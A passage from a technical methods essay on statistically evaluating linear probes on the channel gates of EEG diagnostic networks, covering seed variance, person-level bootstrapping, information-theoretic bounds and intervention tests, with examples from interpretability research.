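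Analysts should publish every seed's score, as Wang and colleagues did. Giving only the lowest and highest scores makes comparisons difficult, because the range tends to widen as seeds are added. Reducing each run to a pass or fail discards information. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, about ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rates. It would have taken about a hundred if each agent had only been marked pass or fail on whether it had learned the task, because 76% of the variance in that verdict was evaluation noise.

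### Resampling people

If all 1,535 test windows were independent, the standard error of one network's balanced accuracy would be

½ √(r₁(1 − r₁)/751 + r₀(1 − r₀)/784)

where r₁ and r₀ are the recalls. With both at 0.938, this is 0.6 points. But the probe's errors on one person's windows tend to occur together. With m windows per person and a correlation of ρ between their errors, n windows are worth only n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At the cohort's average of 155 windows per person, the results are:

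| Correlation within a person | Equivalent independent windows | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,535 | 0.6 points |
| 0.1 | 94 | 2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5.4 points |
| 1 | 10 | 7.6 points |

The third row shows what we would get if only ten people per class counted. Wang and colleagues publish neither the correlation nor the number of people in the test set, so these figures are hypothetical. But even a correlation of 0.1 makes the error four times the naive figure.

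Resampling by person, a form of the bootstrap, avoids estimating the correlation. The analyst draws people at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, counting a person once for each time they are drawn and keeping all of their windows together, and then calculates balanced accuracy. The interval is the middle 95% of the scores from several thousand repetitions. It doesn't include variation from retraining, because the probe's answers stay fixed. Srinivasan and Nordström used the same method to resample 97 whole categories of photographs and got an interval of 91.7% to 95.2% for their AUC.

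With very few groups, a bootstrap sample can contain only one class, which leaves balanced accuracy undefined. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained probes to predict whether a language model would propose a harmful action. For one model, the validation set held 2,560 responses to 11 families of related scenarios, but only two responses were harmful, and both came from the same family. When they resampled the families 10,000 times, 3,491 samples didn't include that family and so had no harmful responses. The expected share is (10/11)¹¹, or 35%.

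They excluded those samples, reported how many there were, and warned that even a narrow interval from the rest would be weak evidence. The warning is right because half the weight in the probe's balanced accuracy of 96.9% comes from its recall on two related harmful responses. Every remaining sample contains the same two, so resampling can't show how the probe would do on other harmful responses.

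In a diagnosis study, each person belongs to one class, so the analyst can resample patients and controls separately to keep both classes in every sample. If the test set has only one patient, however, every sample contains that same patient, and the recall for patients appears to have no uncertainty. Percentile intervals also tend to be too narrow with only five or ten people per class.

A Bayesian calculation is an alternative when the analyst makes one decision per person, for example by averaging the probabilities over all of that person's windows. The 2020 tutorial starts from a flat prior, so the recall of a class with c correct answers out of n has a Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1) distribution. Averaging random draws across the classes gives the distribution of balanced accuracy. If the probe classifies nine of ten patients and eight of ten controls correctly, the observed score is 0.85 and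 the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.93. For data with many trials per person, *Bayesian Mixed-Effects Inference on Classification Performance in Hierarchical Data Sets* (Brodersen, Mathys and colleagues, 2012) develops models that generalise from the individuals to the population.

### Comparing the probe with the classifier

The Alzheimer's probes averaged 16.4 points more than the networks' own classifiers, assuming that both scores come from the same networks. To judge this gap, we need to know how much it varies from seed to seed:

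SD(difference)² = SD(probe)² + SD(classifier)² − 2r × SD(probe) × SD(classifier)

where r is the correlation between the two scores across seeds. The standard deviations are 4.6 points for the probe and 4.8 for the classifier. Without the classifier's score for each seed, r is unknown, and it makes a large difference:

| Correlation across seeds | SD of the difference | 95% t-interval for the gap |
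| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.1 points | 11 to 22 points |
| 0 | 6.7 points | 0 to 33 points |
| −0.9 | 9.2 points | −6 to 39 points |

Three seeds are enough to establish a difference if seeds that produce good classifiers also produce good probes, but if the scores are unrelated, the interval for the difference just reaches zero. Publishing three more numbers would have shown which is the case.

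A paired comparison subtracts the classifier's score from the probe's for each seed, using the same test people and windows. A t-interval can be calculated from these differences as before. Reveron-Fonseca also uses an exact sign-flip test, which suits small numbers of seeds. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test calculates the average difference for every combination of signs and counts how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed average. With three seeds, there are eight combinations, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six seeds (2/64 ≈ 0.03).

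His formula for the number of seeds is 7.85 V/δ², where V is the variance of the paired differences and δ is the gap to detect with 80% power. Detecting a gap of 5 points would require about 14 seeds if the paired differences have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. The formula uses a normal approximation, so it underestimates the number needed when it gives only a few seeds.

The seeds have to be the units in this test. Training three seeds on five folds each gives 15 scores, but they are not independent replications, because the folds share most of their training people. It is safer to average over the folds within each seed and then calculate the spread of the three averages. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning* does this with datasets in place of folds. It warns that standard deviations pooled over seven datasets and three seeds also include differences between the datasets, so they don't isolate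 seed variation.

### Probe weights from different networks

Scores from different seeds can be averaged because they are on the same scale, but probe weights usually differ in scale. If a raw gate varies ten times less in one network than in another, its weight there has to be ten times as large to have the same effect, and the larger weight will dominate the average. Standardising the gates within each network removes this problem.

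Averaging probe weights across networks can still be misleading after standardising. If one network opens a gate more for patients and another opens it more for controls, the gate's weights might be 2 and −2. Their average of 0 makes the gate look irrelevant, although both probes depend on it. If one probe uses only gate 1 and the other uses only gate 2, the average describes a probe that uses both equally, which neither of them does.

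Average differences between the classes are easier to interpret, but they can mislead in the same way. In the three Alzheimer's networks, for example, an average difference of −0.13 between patients and controls could come from a difference of −0.13 in every network, or from −0.39 in one network and zero in the other two. Listing the difference for each seed would distinguish these cases.

To find out why the probe's weights change between seeds, the analyst can keep one network fixed and refit the probe on resampled sets of training people. If the weights vary as much as they do between seeds, there are too few people to determine them, and the networks may not differ at all. If the weights are stable within each network but differ between networks, the gating layers have probably learned different selections. For EEG channels, the analyst can also apply one network's probe to another network's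 gates, standardised with the second network's training data. A good score would mean that the two networks share a pattern, even if the individual weights differ.

### A model results table

The numbers below are invented. The study has 30 patients and 30 controls, divided into ten folds. The analyst retrains the gating layer for every fold and seed. Each person gets one decision, based on the average probability over their windows.

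| Network seed | Probe: recall, patients | Probe: recall, controls | Probe: balanced accuracy | Network's own classifier: balanced accuracy | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.900 | 0.883 | 0.800 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.850 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.850 | 0.817 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.933 | 0.867 | 0.900 | 0.783 | 11.7 |
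| 6 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.817 | 5.0 |
| Mean (SD) | 0.867 (0.047) | 0.883 (0.035) | 0.875 (0.031) | 0.806 (0.029) | 6.9 (2.9) |
| 95% interval over seeds | | | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.78 to 0.84 | 3.9 to 10.0 |
| 95% interval over people | | | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 1 to 13 |

A report of these results could read: "In six networks trained from different seeds, linear probes on the channel gates had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.875 on held-out people (SD 0.031; chance 0.50). The 95% interval was 0.84 to 0.91 over seeds and 0.80 to 0.94 over people. The probes' mean was 6.9 points higher than that of the networks' own classifiers on the same people (3.9 to 10.0 over seeds, 1 to 13 over people)."

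## Why a probe can outscore the network's own classifier

In the Alzheimer's networks, the probe on the channel gates averaged 93.8% balanced accuracy, while the networks' own classifiers averaged 77.4%. If both figures hold for new people, the gates contain information about the diagnosis that the networks' predictions don't reflect. Wang and colleagues hint that this is because the bottleneck limits how much information can flow from the gates to the prediction. The class difference could also disappear earlier, when the network averages the gated features, or it could reach z in a form that the output stage uses poorly. The classifier may also have overfitted to its training patients, or the probe's score may be too high.

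### What the data-processing inequality allows

Mutual information, I(Y; A), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. If a network computes B from A alone, with or without random noise, then by the data-processing inequality

I(Y; B) ≤ I(Y; A)

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for errors on two-class problems. The best possible classifier working from B makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier working from A. (The best possible classifier knows the true probability of each class for every input, which no trained classifier does.)

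In the EEG network, neither the gates nor z can hold more class information than H. If a probe on the gates really scored 93.8%, some classifier on CodeBrain's features could score at least as high. The linear head reached only 75.2% on those features.

Either g or z can hold more class information, because the content of the recording passes alongside the gates and the inequality therefore sets no limit between them. Two toy networks, each with two channels and one feature per channel, show the extremes. In both, the classifier receives only the gated sum, g[1]H[1] + g[2]H[2].

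| Toy network | Class | Features H | Gates g | Gated sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant gates | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Constant gates | 0 | (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| Cancelling features | 1 | (1, −1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 0 |
| Cancelling features | 0 | (2, −2) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 |

When the gates are constant, a probe on them scores at chance even though the classifier is perfect. The probe is perfect with cancelling features, but the classifier scores at chance because its input is always 0. A small MLP can easily produce the gates for the cancelling case. If each channel's score is 5.78 − 3.58|H[j]|, the scores are 2.20 for class 1 and −1.38 for class 0, and the sigmoid gives gates of 0.9 and 0.2.

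But training is unlikely to leave a network in exactly that state. If gate 1 opens slightly more for class 1 and gate 2 closes slightly, to (0.95, 0.85), the sum moves to 0.1. The classifier can use that difference, so training tends to increase it.

Partial loss is more plausible. Suppose one channel's gate averages 0.9 in controls and 0.7 in patients, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. A threshold at 0.8 classifies 97.7% of windows correctly. If the channel's feature has the same distribution in both groups, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best threshold on the product of gate and feature classifies only about 61% correctly, because the feature varies far more than the gate. The Alzheimer's gates had gaps of this size, up to 0.23, so a similar loss could occur there. But a real summary has many features per channel, and later layers could combine them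 to recover some of the difference.

### From accuracy to bits

Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information. Once we have the probe's answer, we only need to know whether it was right to find the true class. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, the remaining uncertainty is at most

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits. Two equally common classes start with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gates must hold at least 1 − h(ε) bits about the class. The two groups in the Alzheimer's test set are almost equal in size, which lets us use balanced accuracy for 1 − ε:

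| Source of the score | Balanced accuracy | Minimum information about the diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate probe, seed 42 | 94.8% | 0.71 bits |
| Gate probe, seed 2025 | 97.9% | 0.85 bits |
| Gate probe, seed 3407 | 88.8% | 0.49 bits |
| Gate probe, average score | 93.8% | 0.67 bits |
| Networks' own classifiers | 77.4% | 0.23 bits |
| Linear head on CodeBrain's features | 75.2% | 0.19 bits |

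These are lower limits, and they assume the measured scores are exact. The probe's interval over seeds, calculated earlier, extended down to 0.68, and a score that low would guarantee only 0.10 bits.

Lower limits also can't show that z holds less than the gates, because z could hold the full bit and the classifier could still score 77.4% by using it badly. If 77.4% were the best accuracy any classifier could get from z, z would hold between 0.23 and 0.55 bits. The lower figure applies if every window gives equally reliable evidence. The higher one applies if z settles the diagnosis for 54.8% of windows and gives no clue for the other 45.2%, half of which the classifier guesses correctly. Even at the higher figure, z would hold less than the gates' 0.67 bits, so the network would have lost at least 0.12 bits between H and z.

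Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, also find that accuracy is only a loose guide to information. They probed a speech model for the word being spoken, using either a linear probe or all the model's remaining layers, which they retrained. At early layers, the retrained layers extracted more information than the linear probe but had slightly lower accuracy. When two classifiers differ only slightly in accuracy, the less accurate one can therefore be extracting more information. A gap of 16 points is harder to dismiss for this reason.

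### Can the bottleneck lose one bit?

The bottleneck's penalty on information is an upper limit on how much the random draw of z can convey about the recording. In their calibration table, Wang and colleagues report its value at the end of training for three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Both weights fixed at 1 | Learned weights (the full design) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TUAB (abnormal recordings) | 48.1 nats | 43.9 nats |
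| TUEV (six event types) | 30.0 nats | 28.2 nats |
| TUSZ (seizures) | 39.2 nats | 39.2 nats |

Another table in the paper, with figures described as per-sample values, gives 106.2 nats for the full design on TUEV. The two tables may therefore average differently, but the higher value would only strengthen the argument here.

The upper limit of 43.9 nats on TUAB is about 63 bits, or roughly one bit for each of the 64 numbers in z. A two-class label needs at most one bit, so the limit alone can't explain why a network would lose the label.

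Even with a high limit, z may not carry the label, because the network can fill it with other information, such as the clues to people's identity that it kept on TUAB. On the same benchmark, the full design's log loss was 0.427 nats. If normal and abnormal windows were equally common, that corresponds to about 0.38 bits of usable information about the label, out of the 63 bits the penalty allowed.

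The penalty doesn't make it impossible for the network to send the label, and is unlikely to discourage it either, because dropping the label would save far less on the penalty than it could add to the classification loss. Suppose one number in z has mean 2 for patients and −2 for controls, with a variance of 0.25. Even a random draw from it would identify the class 99.997% of the time. As in the earlier example, the penalty would be about 2.3 nats, which adds only about 0.0002 to the loss at the default weighting. Knowing the class for certain would reduce the classification loss by up to 0.69.

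Wang and colleagues give no penalty figure for the two-class Alzheimer's network, but we can calculate a minimum for the four-stage network. They report that the standard Gaussian supplies on average 3% of the precision of z (1/s², where s² is the variance). The standard Gaussian always contributes 1 to this precision in the merging formula, so its share equals s², and the average variance of z must be 0.03. With that variance, the term ½(s² − 1 − ln s²) is about 1.27 nats per number, or roughly 80 nats (115 bits) for all 64. Uneven variances or nonzero means would raise the total. The two-class network's penalty could be different, but that network had the same default settings.

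The gated head without a bottleneck scored 75.6% on Alzheimer's or control, slightly below the 77.4% of the full design. This also suggests that the bottleneck wasn't discarding a difference worth 16 points, since removing it should then have raised the score. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the head without a bottleneck may have learned different gates. On TUAB, for example, its time gates covered a range of 0.137, compared with 0.316 in the full design.

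Bottlenecks in other networks can lose label information. In *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, Sevetlidis (2026) trained an encoder to compress its input into a single noisy number for a two-class task, then froze it and trained a new output stage to predict probabilities. The accuracy was 74.9%, the same as that of a network with access to the full input, but the log loss was 0.516 nats, compared with 0.499 for the full-input network. Retraining the encoder as well reduced the log loss to 0.500, so the missing information was still in the input.

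He also shows that the label information a representation drops equals the lowest log loss achievable from that representation minus the lowest achievable from the full input. In his experiment, a bottleneck far narrower than 64 numbers raised log loss by about 0.017 nats and did not measurably reduce accuracy. The EEG gap is in accuracy and is much larger, which is another reason to look for causes beyond the bottleneck.

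### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for limited readers. They start by choosing a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(Y | A) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it predicts Y from A, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without A. The usable information is

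I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A)

If V contains every possible predictor, this difference is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, it is the information a linear probe can extract, given enough data. Pimentel and colleagues treated it as a lower limit on the total information, so they attributed a low value to a shortcoming of the probe. Xu and colleagues consider it worth measuring in itself.

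Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain versions hold the same information about the message's topic. A language program can identify the topic from the plain text but gets almost no information about it from the encrypted version, so decryption increases usable information without increasing total information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies usable information to testing datasets, makes the same point about features in general.

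The cancelling toy network shows how this can happen with gates. Suppose its features are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often for class 1, and (2, −2) or (−2, 2) equally often for class 0. The gates depend only on the size of the features, so they stay at 0.9 and 0.2.

| Values | Total information about the class | Usable by logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features H | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Gates g | 1 bit | 1 bit |
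| Gated sum | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The features have the same average in both classes, so the best logistic regression on H has weights of zero. The gating layer converts the class difference into a form that a linear probe can use, but the sum then removes it, and no classifier can recover it from the result. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the case in the first row, where a representation contains a lot of information about a label but encodes it so nonlinearly that little of it is linearly usable.

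Choi and colleagues observed a similar effect across the 24 layers of their speech model. A linear probe seemed to extract the most information about words from the middle layers, although no layer can hold more of this information than an earlier one. An MLP probe extracted more than the linear probe, and retraining the remaining layers extracted more still. Later layers still held the information, but partly in a nonlinear form.

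Usable information can explain why a gate probe might beat the linear head on CodeBrain's features. It is less helpful in explaining why the probe might beat the network's own classifier, a small MLP that can represent any rule that logistic regression can, and more. The classifier's disadvantage would have to come from its input or its training.

### A jet tagger whose output stage misreads an earlier layer

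*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) found class information in a form that a trained output stage couldn't use. Rai and Ganguly trained a network of about 1.3 million parameters on simulated jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, to distinguish jets started by top quarks from those started by lighter quarks and gluons. Four layers process the particles, and two class-attention blocks then collect the results for the output stage.

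They measured the class information at each depth in two ways, after averaging the representation over a jet's particles. The first, known as the logit lens, applies the network's own trained output stage to the intermediate values. The second is a new logistic regression for each layer, which they trained on 7,000 jets and tested on 3,000. Both scores are AUCs:

| Depth | Trained output stage | New linear probe |
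| --- | --- | --- |
| Input to the particle layers | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| After particle layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| After particle layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| After particle layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| After particle layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| After class-attention block 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| After class-attention block 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

After particle layer 4, the output stage gives an AUC of 0.111, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because it ranks most top-quark jets below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.889, so the layer's values hold class information. The new probe separates the classes from these values almost as well as the complete network does from its final layer. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the first class-attention block mainly rotates the existing class signal into the directions that the output stage uses. Without the probes, the jump from 0.111 to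 0.973 would have suggested that the network first separated the classes in that block.

The rise in the probe's AUC from 0.918 to 0.977 doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. Each particle layer works on the individual particles, while the probe receives only their average. As with the gates, not all the information has to pass through the probe's input.

The jet tagger shows that a new probe can succeed where a trained output stage fails on the same values. However, its output stage was never trained on particle layer 4, and the probe's advantage is gone by the end of the network. The EEG classifier was trained directly on z, and training adjusted both to suit each other, so a simple rotation between them should not have remained after training. If a new probe did much better than the classifier on z itself, poor optimisation or overfitting would be a more likely cause.

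### Overfitting and an inflated probe score

The network's head has to learn two sets of gates, two expert networks and an output stage from data on perhaps a few dozen people. If the gates generalized well to new people but the later stages didn't, a new 59-parameter probe could outscore the classifier.

Turgeman and Tirer show how much training set size can matter. They analyse a classifier for two equally common classes, each a cloud of points around its own average. The classifier estimates the two averages from N training examples per class and assigns each new point to the class with the nearer estimate. Discarding dimensions that contain no class difference can't help the best possible classifier, but they prove that it helps this one for any finite N. If the clouds are far enough apart for perfect estimates to give 97.7% accuracy, their approximate formula gives about 70% with 20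 examples per class and 2,000 dimensions. With 58 dimensions and the same class difference, it gives about 95%.

The EEG gates differ somewhat from this example. Turgeman and Tirer find their useful dimensions without labels, while the gating layer learned from the same patients' diagnoses as the rest of the head and could overfit them too. The linear head is also much simpler than the full design and scored 75.2%, and overfitting in the later stages alone would not explain why it did no better.

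The probe's 93.8% from the gates looks surprising because the four heads all scored between 75.2% and 77.5%. The gates come from the same frozen features, and only the classifier's loss trained them to separate the classes, since the two gate penalties don't use the labels. If the probe's score is right, the gates carry enough information to classify about 94% of windows from new people correctly, while the classifier that trained them gets 77% right. Leakage, which the published account doesn't rule out, could produce the same gap and is at least as plausible as a loss of information inside the network.

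### Finding where the score drops

A series of probes could distinguish most of these explanations. The analyst trains one on the gates, one on the gated summaries and one on the means of z, and scores all three and the classifier on the same new people. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern that each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Gates g | Summaries e | Means of z | Network's classifier |
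| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging hides the class difference | 94% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| The step from e to z loses it | 94% | 94% | 77% | 77% |
| The output stage reads z badly | 94% | 94% | 94% | 77% |
| The original probe score was inflated | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The probes on e and z should include an MLP as well as a linear probe, because the linear score could also drop if the class difference became nonlinear. In the second row, retraining the head with the information penalty set to zero would help show whether the penalty is responsible. If the score on z stays at 77%, the expert networks have probably overfitted or trained badly. In the third row, a classifier score near 100% on its training patients would point to overfitting, while a score near 77% would mean that the output stage never learned to use what z contains.

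## Testing whether the classifier uses what the probe reads

If a probe on z scored 94%, the class information would have reached the classifier's input, but the classifier might still base its answers on something else in z. More probes can't settle this, because each one is a new classifier with its own weights. The analyst has to examine the network's own answers and, ideally, change the gates to see whether those answers change.

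### Properties a network has no use for

The earlier example of networks that encode a useless property comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020). They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the training data kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on samples of the same size from the unrestricted data. They then fitted a probe (a small MLP) to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences.

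For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs only and 82.9% after training on the varied sample. The experiment covered four types of network and two more properties, whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. Holding a property constant in training never changed the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of network, still above the 50% expected from guessing. CodeBrain's features play a similar role in the EEG network, so its gates may differ between patients and controls simply because the features do.

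The parallel isn't exact, because tense was useless for the language networks' task, while the EEG network is trained to predict the diagnosis. But that training rewards only class information that reaches z, and the gates can also hold class information that doesn't reach z.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses the properties that a probe can read from its hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from those states and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this on what was left until no classifier could beat always guessing the most common answer by more than a point. They then passed the altered states to BERT's output layer and counted how many words it still predicted correctly. Without any removal, it got 94% right.

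| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after removing as many random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
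| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily predict where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not reduce performance. Removing part-of-speech information (12 tags) reduced performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in performance.

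The random control is essential. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but their evidence is weak because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states at random did nearly as much damage as removing the information about grammatical relations.

Their result for phrase boundaries also depends on the setting. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. So a property can be irrelevant in one setting and slightly useful in another.

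### The same gap in recent networks

A probe's accuracy can understate or overstate how much a network uses the information being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes could barely predict the count from the image patches that contained objects, but replacing those patches' internal values could change the network's answer. In the final layers, probes predicted the count well from the same patches, but replacing the values had little effect. The network collects its answer in a separate summary token, which no longer seemed to draw on the patches in the final layers.

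*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe for truthfulness on Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters. The study split the model's hidden states into many features and switched off groups of equal size. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe's weights alone were not enough to identify which features the model used.

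*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper separation between the features that drive a probe and those that drive the model's output in a smaller Gemma model. Switching off features that contributed only to a toxicity probe reduced the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next word. Switching off features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where switching off the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

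This comparison is partly biased towards finding a separation, because the next word after a toxic passage often has nothing to do with toxicity. In a diagnostic network, the probe and the classifier predict the same label, so they are more likely to depend on the same information.

Perfect probe accuracy doesn't show which layer to intervene on. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full hidden state scored 100% at all 32 layers of a model, but intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

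### Comparing answers window by window

Before changing the network, the analyst can compare the probe's prediction with the classifier's on every test example, which takes very little work. The classifier's errors are the most informative cases, because if the classifier uses the class information in the gates, the probe should often make the same mistakes.

The published averages for the two-class Alzheimer's networks already limit how often this can happen. Suppose the probe's 93.8% and the classifier's 77.4% come from the same windows. The two classes are almost equal in size, so out of 1,000 windows the probe would get about 62 wrong and the classifier about 226. The overlap between these errors is unknown:

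| Overlap of the errors | Both wrong | Classifier wrong, probe right | Total agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 226 | 71.2% |
| What independent errors would give | 14 | 212 | 74.0% |
| As large as possible | 62 | 164 | 83.6% |

Even if the probe's errors overlap with the classifier's as much as possible, the probe is right on at least 164 of the 226 windows the classifier gets wrong, or 73%. On those windows, the probe found the correct diagnosis from the gates, but the network gave the other one. The classifier therefore can't be using only the probe's direction, although it may give that direction some weight. This argument fails if the probe's score is inflated.

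Overall agreement between the probe and the classifier is a poor measure because two good classifiers will agree on most windows whatever information they use. A better measure is the correlation between their scores within a single class, for example among patients only. A correlation near zero would suggest that the classifier makes little use of what the probe reads. A high correlation would be weaker evidence that the classifier does use it, because a noisy recording could distort both scores.

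Wang and colleagues compared gate values on correctly and incorrectly classified windows, without using a probe. For four-stage Alzheimer's classification, the regional averages were nearly identical. For seizures, gate values were much higher on the incorrectly classified windows. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gating layer opens too many channels when the input is ambiguous.

Gates averaged 0.18 to 0.28 in windows with seizures and 0.08 to 0.11 in the others, so another explanation is possible. If most errors with high gates were false alarms, the classifier may have been following seizure-like gates, but if most were missed seizures, it gave the wrong answer despite them. Separating the errors by true class would show which is the case.

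### Overriding the gates with a constant

The simplest intervention replaces the gate values with constants just before they multiply the features and leaves the rest of the trained network unchanged. The best constant for each gate when testing for class information is the midpoint between its average in patients and its average in controls. Everyone then gets the same gate vector, with the gates at roughly their usual level.

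If the network's scores hardly change, they don't depend on variation in the gates, including differences between classes. If accuracy falls, the variation matters, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to class. For example, a gate might close whenever its electrode comes loose. Holding that gate half open would let noise into the summary and cause errors, even if electrodes came loose equally often in patients and controls.

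Wang and colleagues ran a cruder version of this test. They set every time gate to the same value v and measured balanced accuracy at eight values of v from 0 to 0.999. In the network for cerebrovascular disease, reducing v from 0.999 to 0 lowered balanced accuracy by 7.3 points, with no sudden drop. In the network for depression, it fell by 44.1 points when v was reduced from 0.6 to 0.5. They conclude that the time gates only weakly affect the diagnosis of cerebrovascular disease, but that the gates must be almost fully open to diagnose depression.

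Both figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy reported elsewhere in the paper. The cerebrovascular network averaged 58.0% over three seeds, only 8 points above chance. If the network in this test scored about the same, the effect was not weak, because a loss of 7.3 points removed nearly all of its accuracy above chance.

The depression network averaged 58.8%. A fall of 44.1 points would leave it at 14.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. To fall that far without dropping below chance, the network would have had to start at 94.1% or higher. The test may have used an unusually good network or a different measure. If the measure was plain accuracy, for example, a network that switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other would lose 44 points on classes split 72 to 28.

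Even if the figures are right, they only show whether the diagnosis needs open time gates. The cerebrovascular time gates were saturated, so setting them to their average of 0.998 would erase every class difference in the gates while barely changing the time summary. Setting them to 0 removes the summary altogether, so a loss of accuracy shows that the summary was useful but not that its gates differed between patients and controls. The depression result has the same limitation.

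Extreme constants also create inputs that the later layers never received in training. At v = 0, the time summary is all zeros, so the time expert sends the same Gaussian to the merging step for every recording. This can do more harm than having no time expert. When Wang and colleagues removed the cerebrovascular network's time expert by setting its weight a_t to 0, the loss was only 3.7 points, compared with 7.3 points from closing the gates. Some of the 7.3-point loss may therefore come from a misleading constant rather than missing evidence.

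They also removed the experts from the other networks. On four-stage Alzheimer's, balanced accuracy fell by 2.8 points without the time expert and by 2.6 points without the channel expert. On TUAB, the losses were 22.6 and 30.1 points, respectively.

The Alzheimer's losses are probably small because the experts provide much of the same information, so each can largely replace the other. The channel expert supplied 55% of the precision of z on average, and the time expert 43%. Removing both would reduce the classifier to chance, a loss of about 13.5 points from the network's average of 38.5%, but the separate losses add up to only 5.4 points.

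With such redundancy, any of these interventions can miss information that the classifier uses. Removing an expert also doesn't test its gates alone, because it removes the selected features too. The small loss from removing the channel expert suggests that its gates contributed little that the time expert couldn't supply, but it can't show whether the class differences in those gates influenced the classifier.

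### Swapping gates between classes

A more specific test gives one person's features another person's gates. For a patient with features H and a control with gates g′, the network computes

e′ = (1/C) Σ g′[j] H[j]

and continues from there. If the classifier uses class information in the gates, its answer should move towards "control". Each donated gate vector is one that the network really produced, so its values are realistic.

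The combination of gates and features is still new, however. The donor's gates may shut out an electrode that was noisy in the donor's recording and let through one that is noisy in the patient's. A swap between two patients measures the damage from such mismatches. These invented numbers show the average probability of disease that two networks give to patients' windows:

| Gates combined with the patient's features | Network A | Network B |
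| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient's own | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Another patient's | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| A control's | 0.73 | 0.49 |

In network A, almost any other person's gates have the same effect, so the loss comes from the mismatch. In network B, a control's gates reduce the probability by a further 25 points, which is evidence that the network uses the class difference. The reverse swap, with patients' gates on controls' features, should raise the probability.

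The analyst should measure the network's score as well as its final answer, because a swap can lower the predicted probability of disease from 95% to 88% without changing the answer from "disease".

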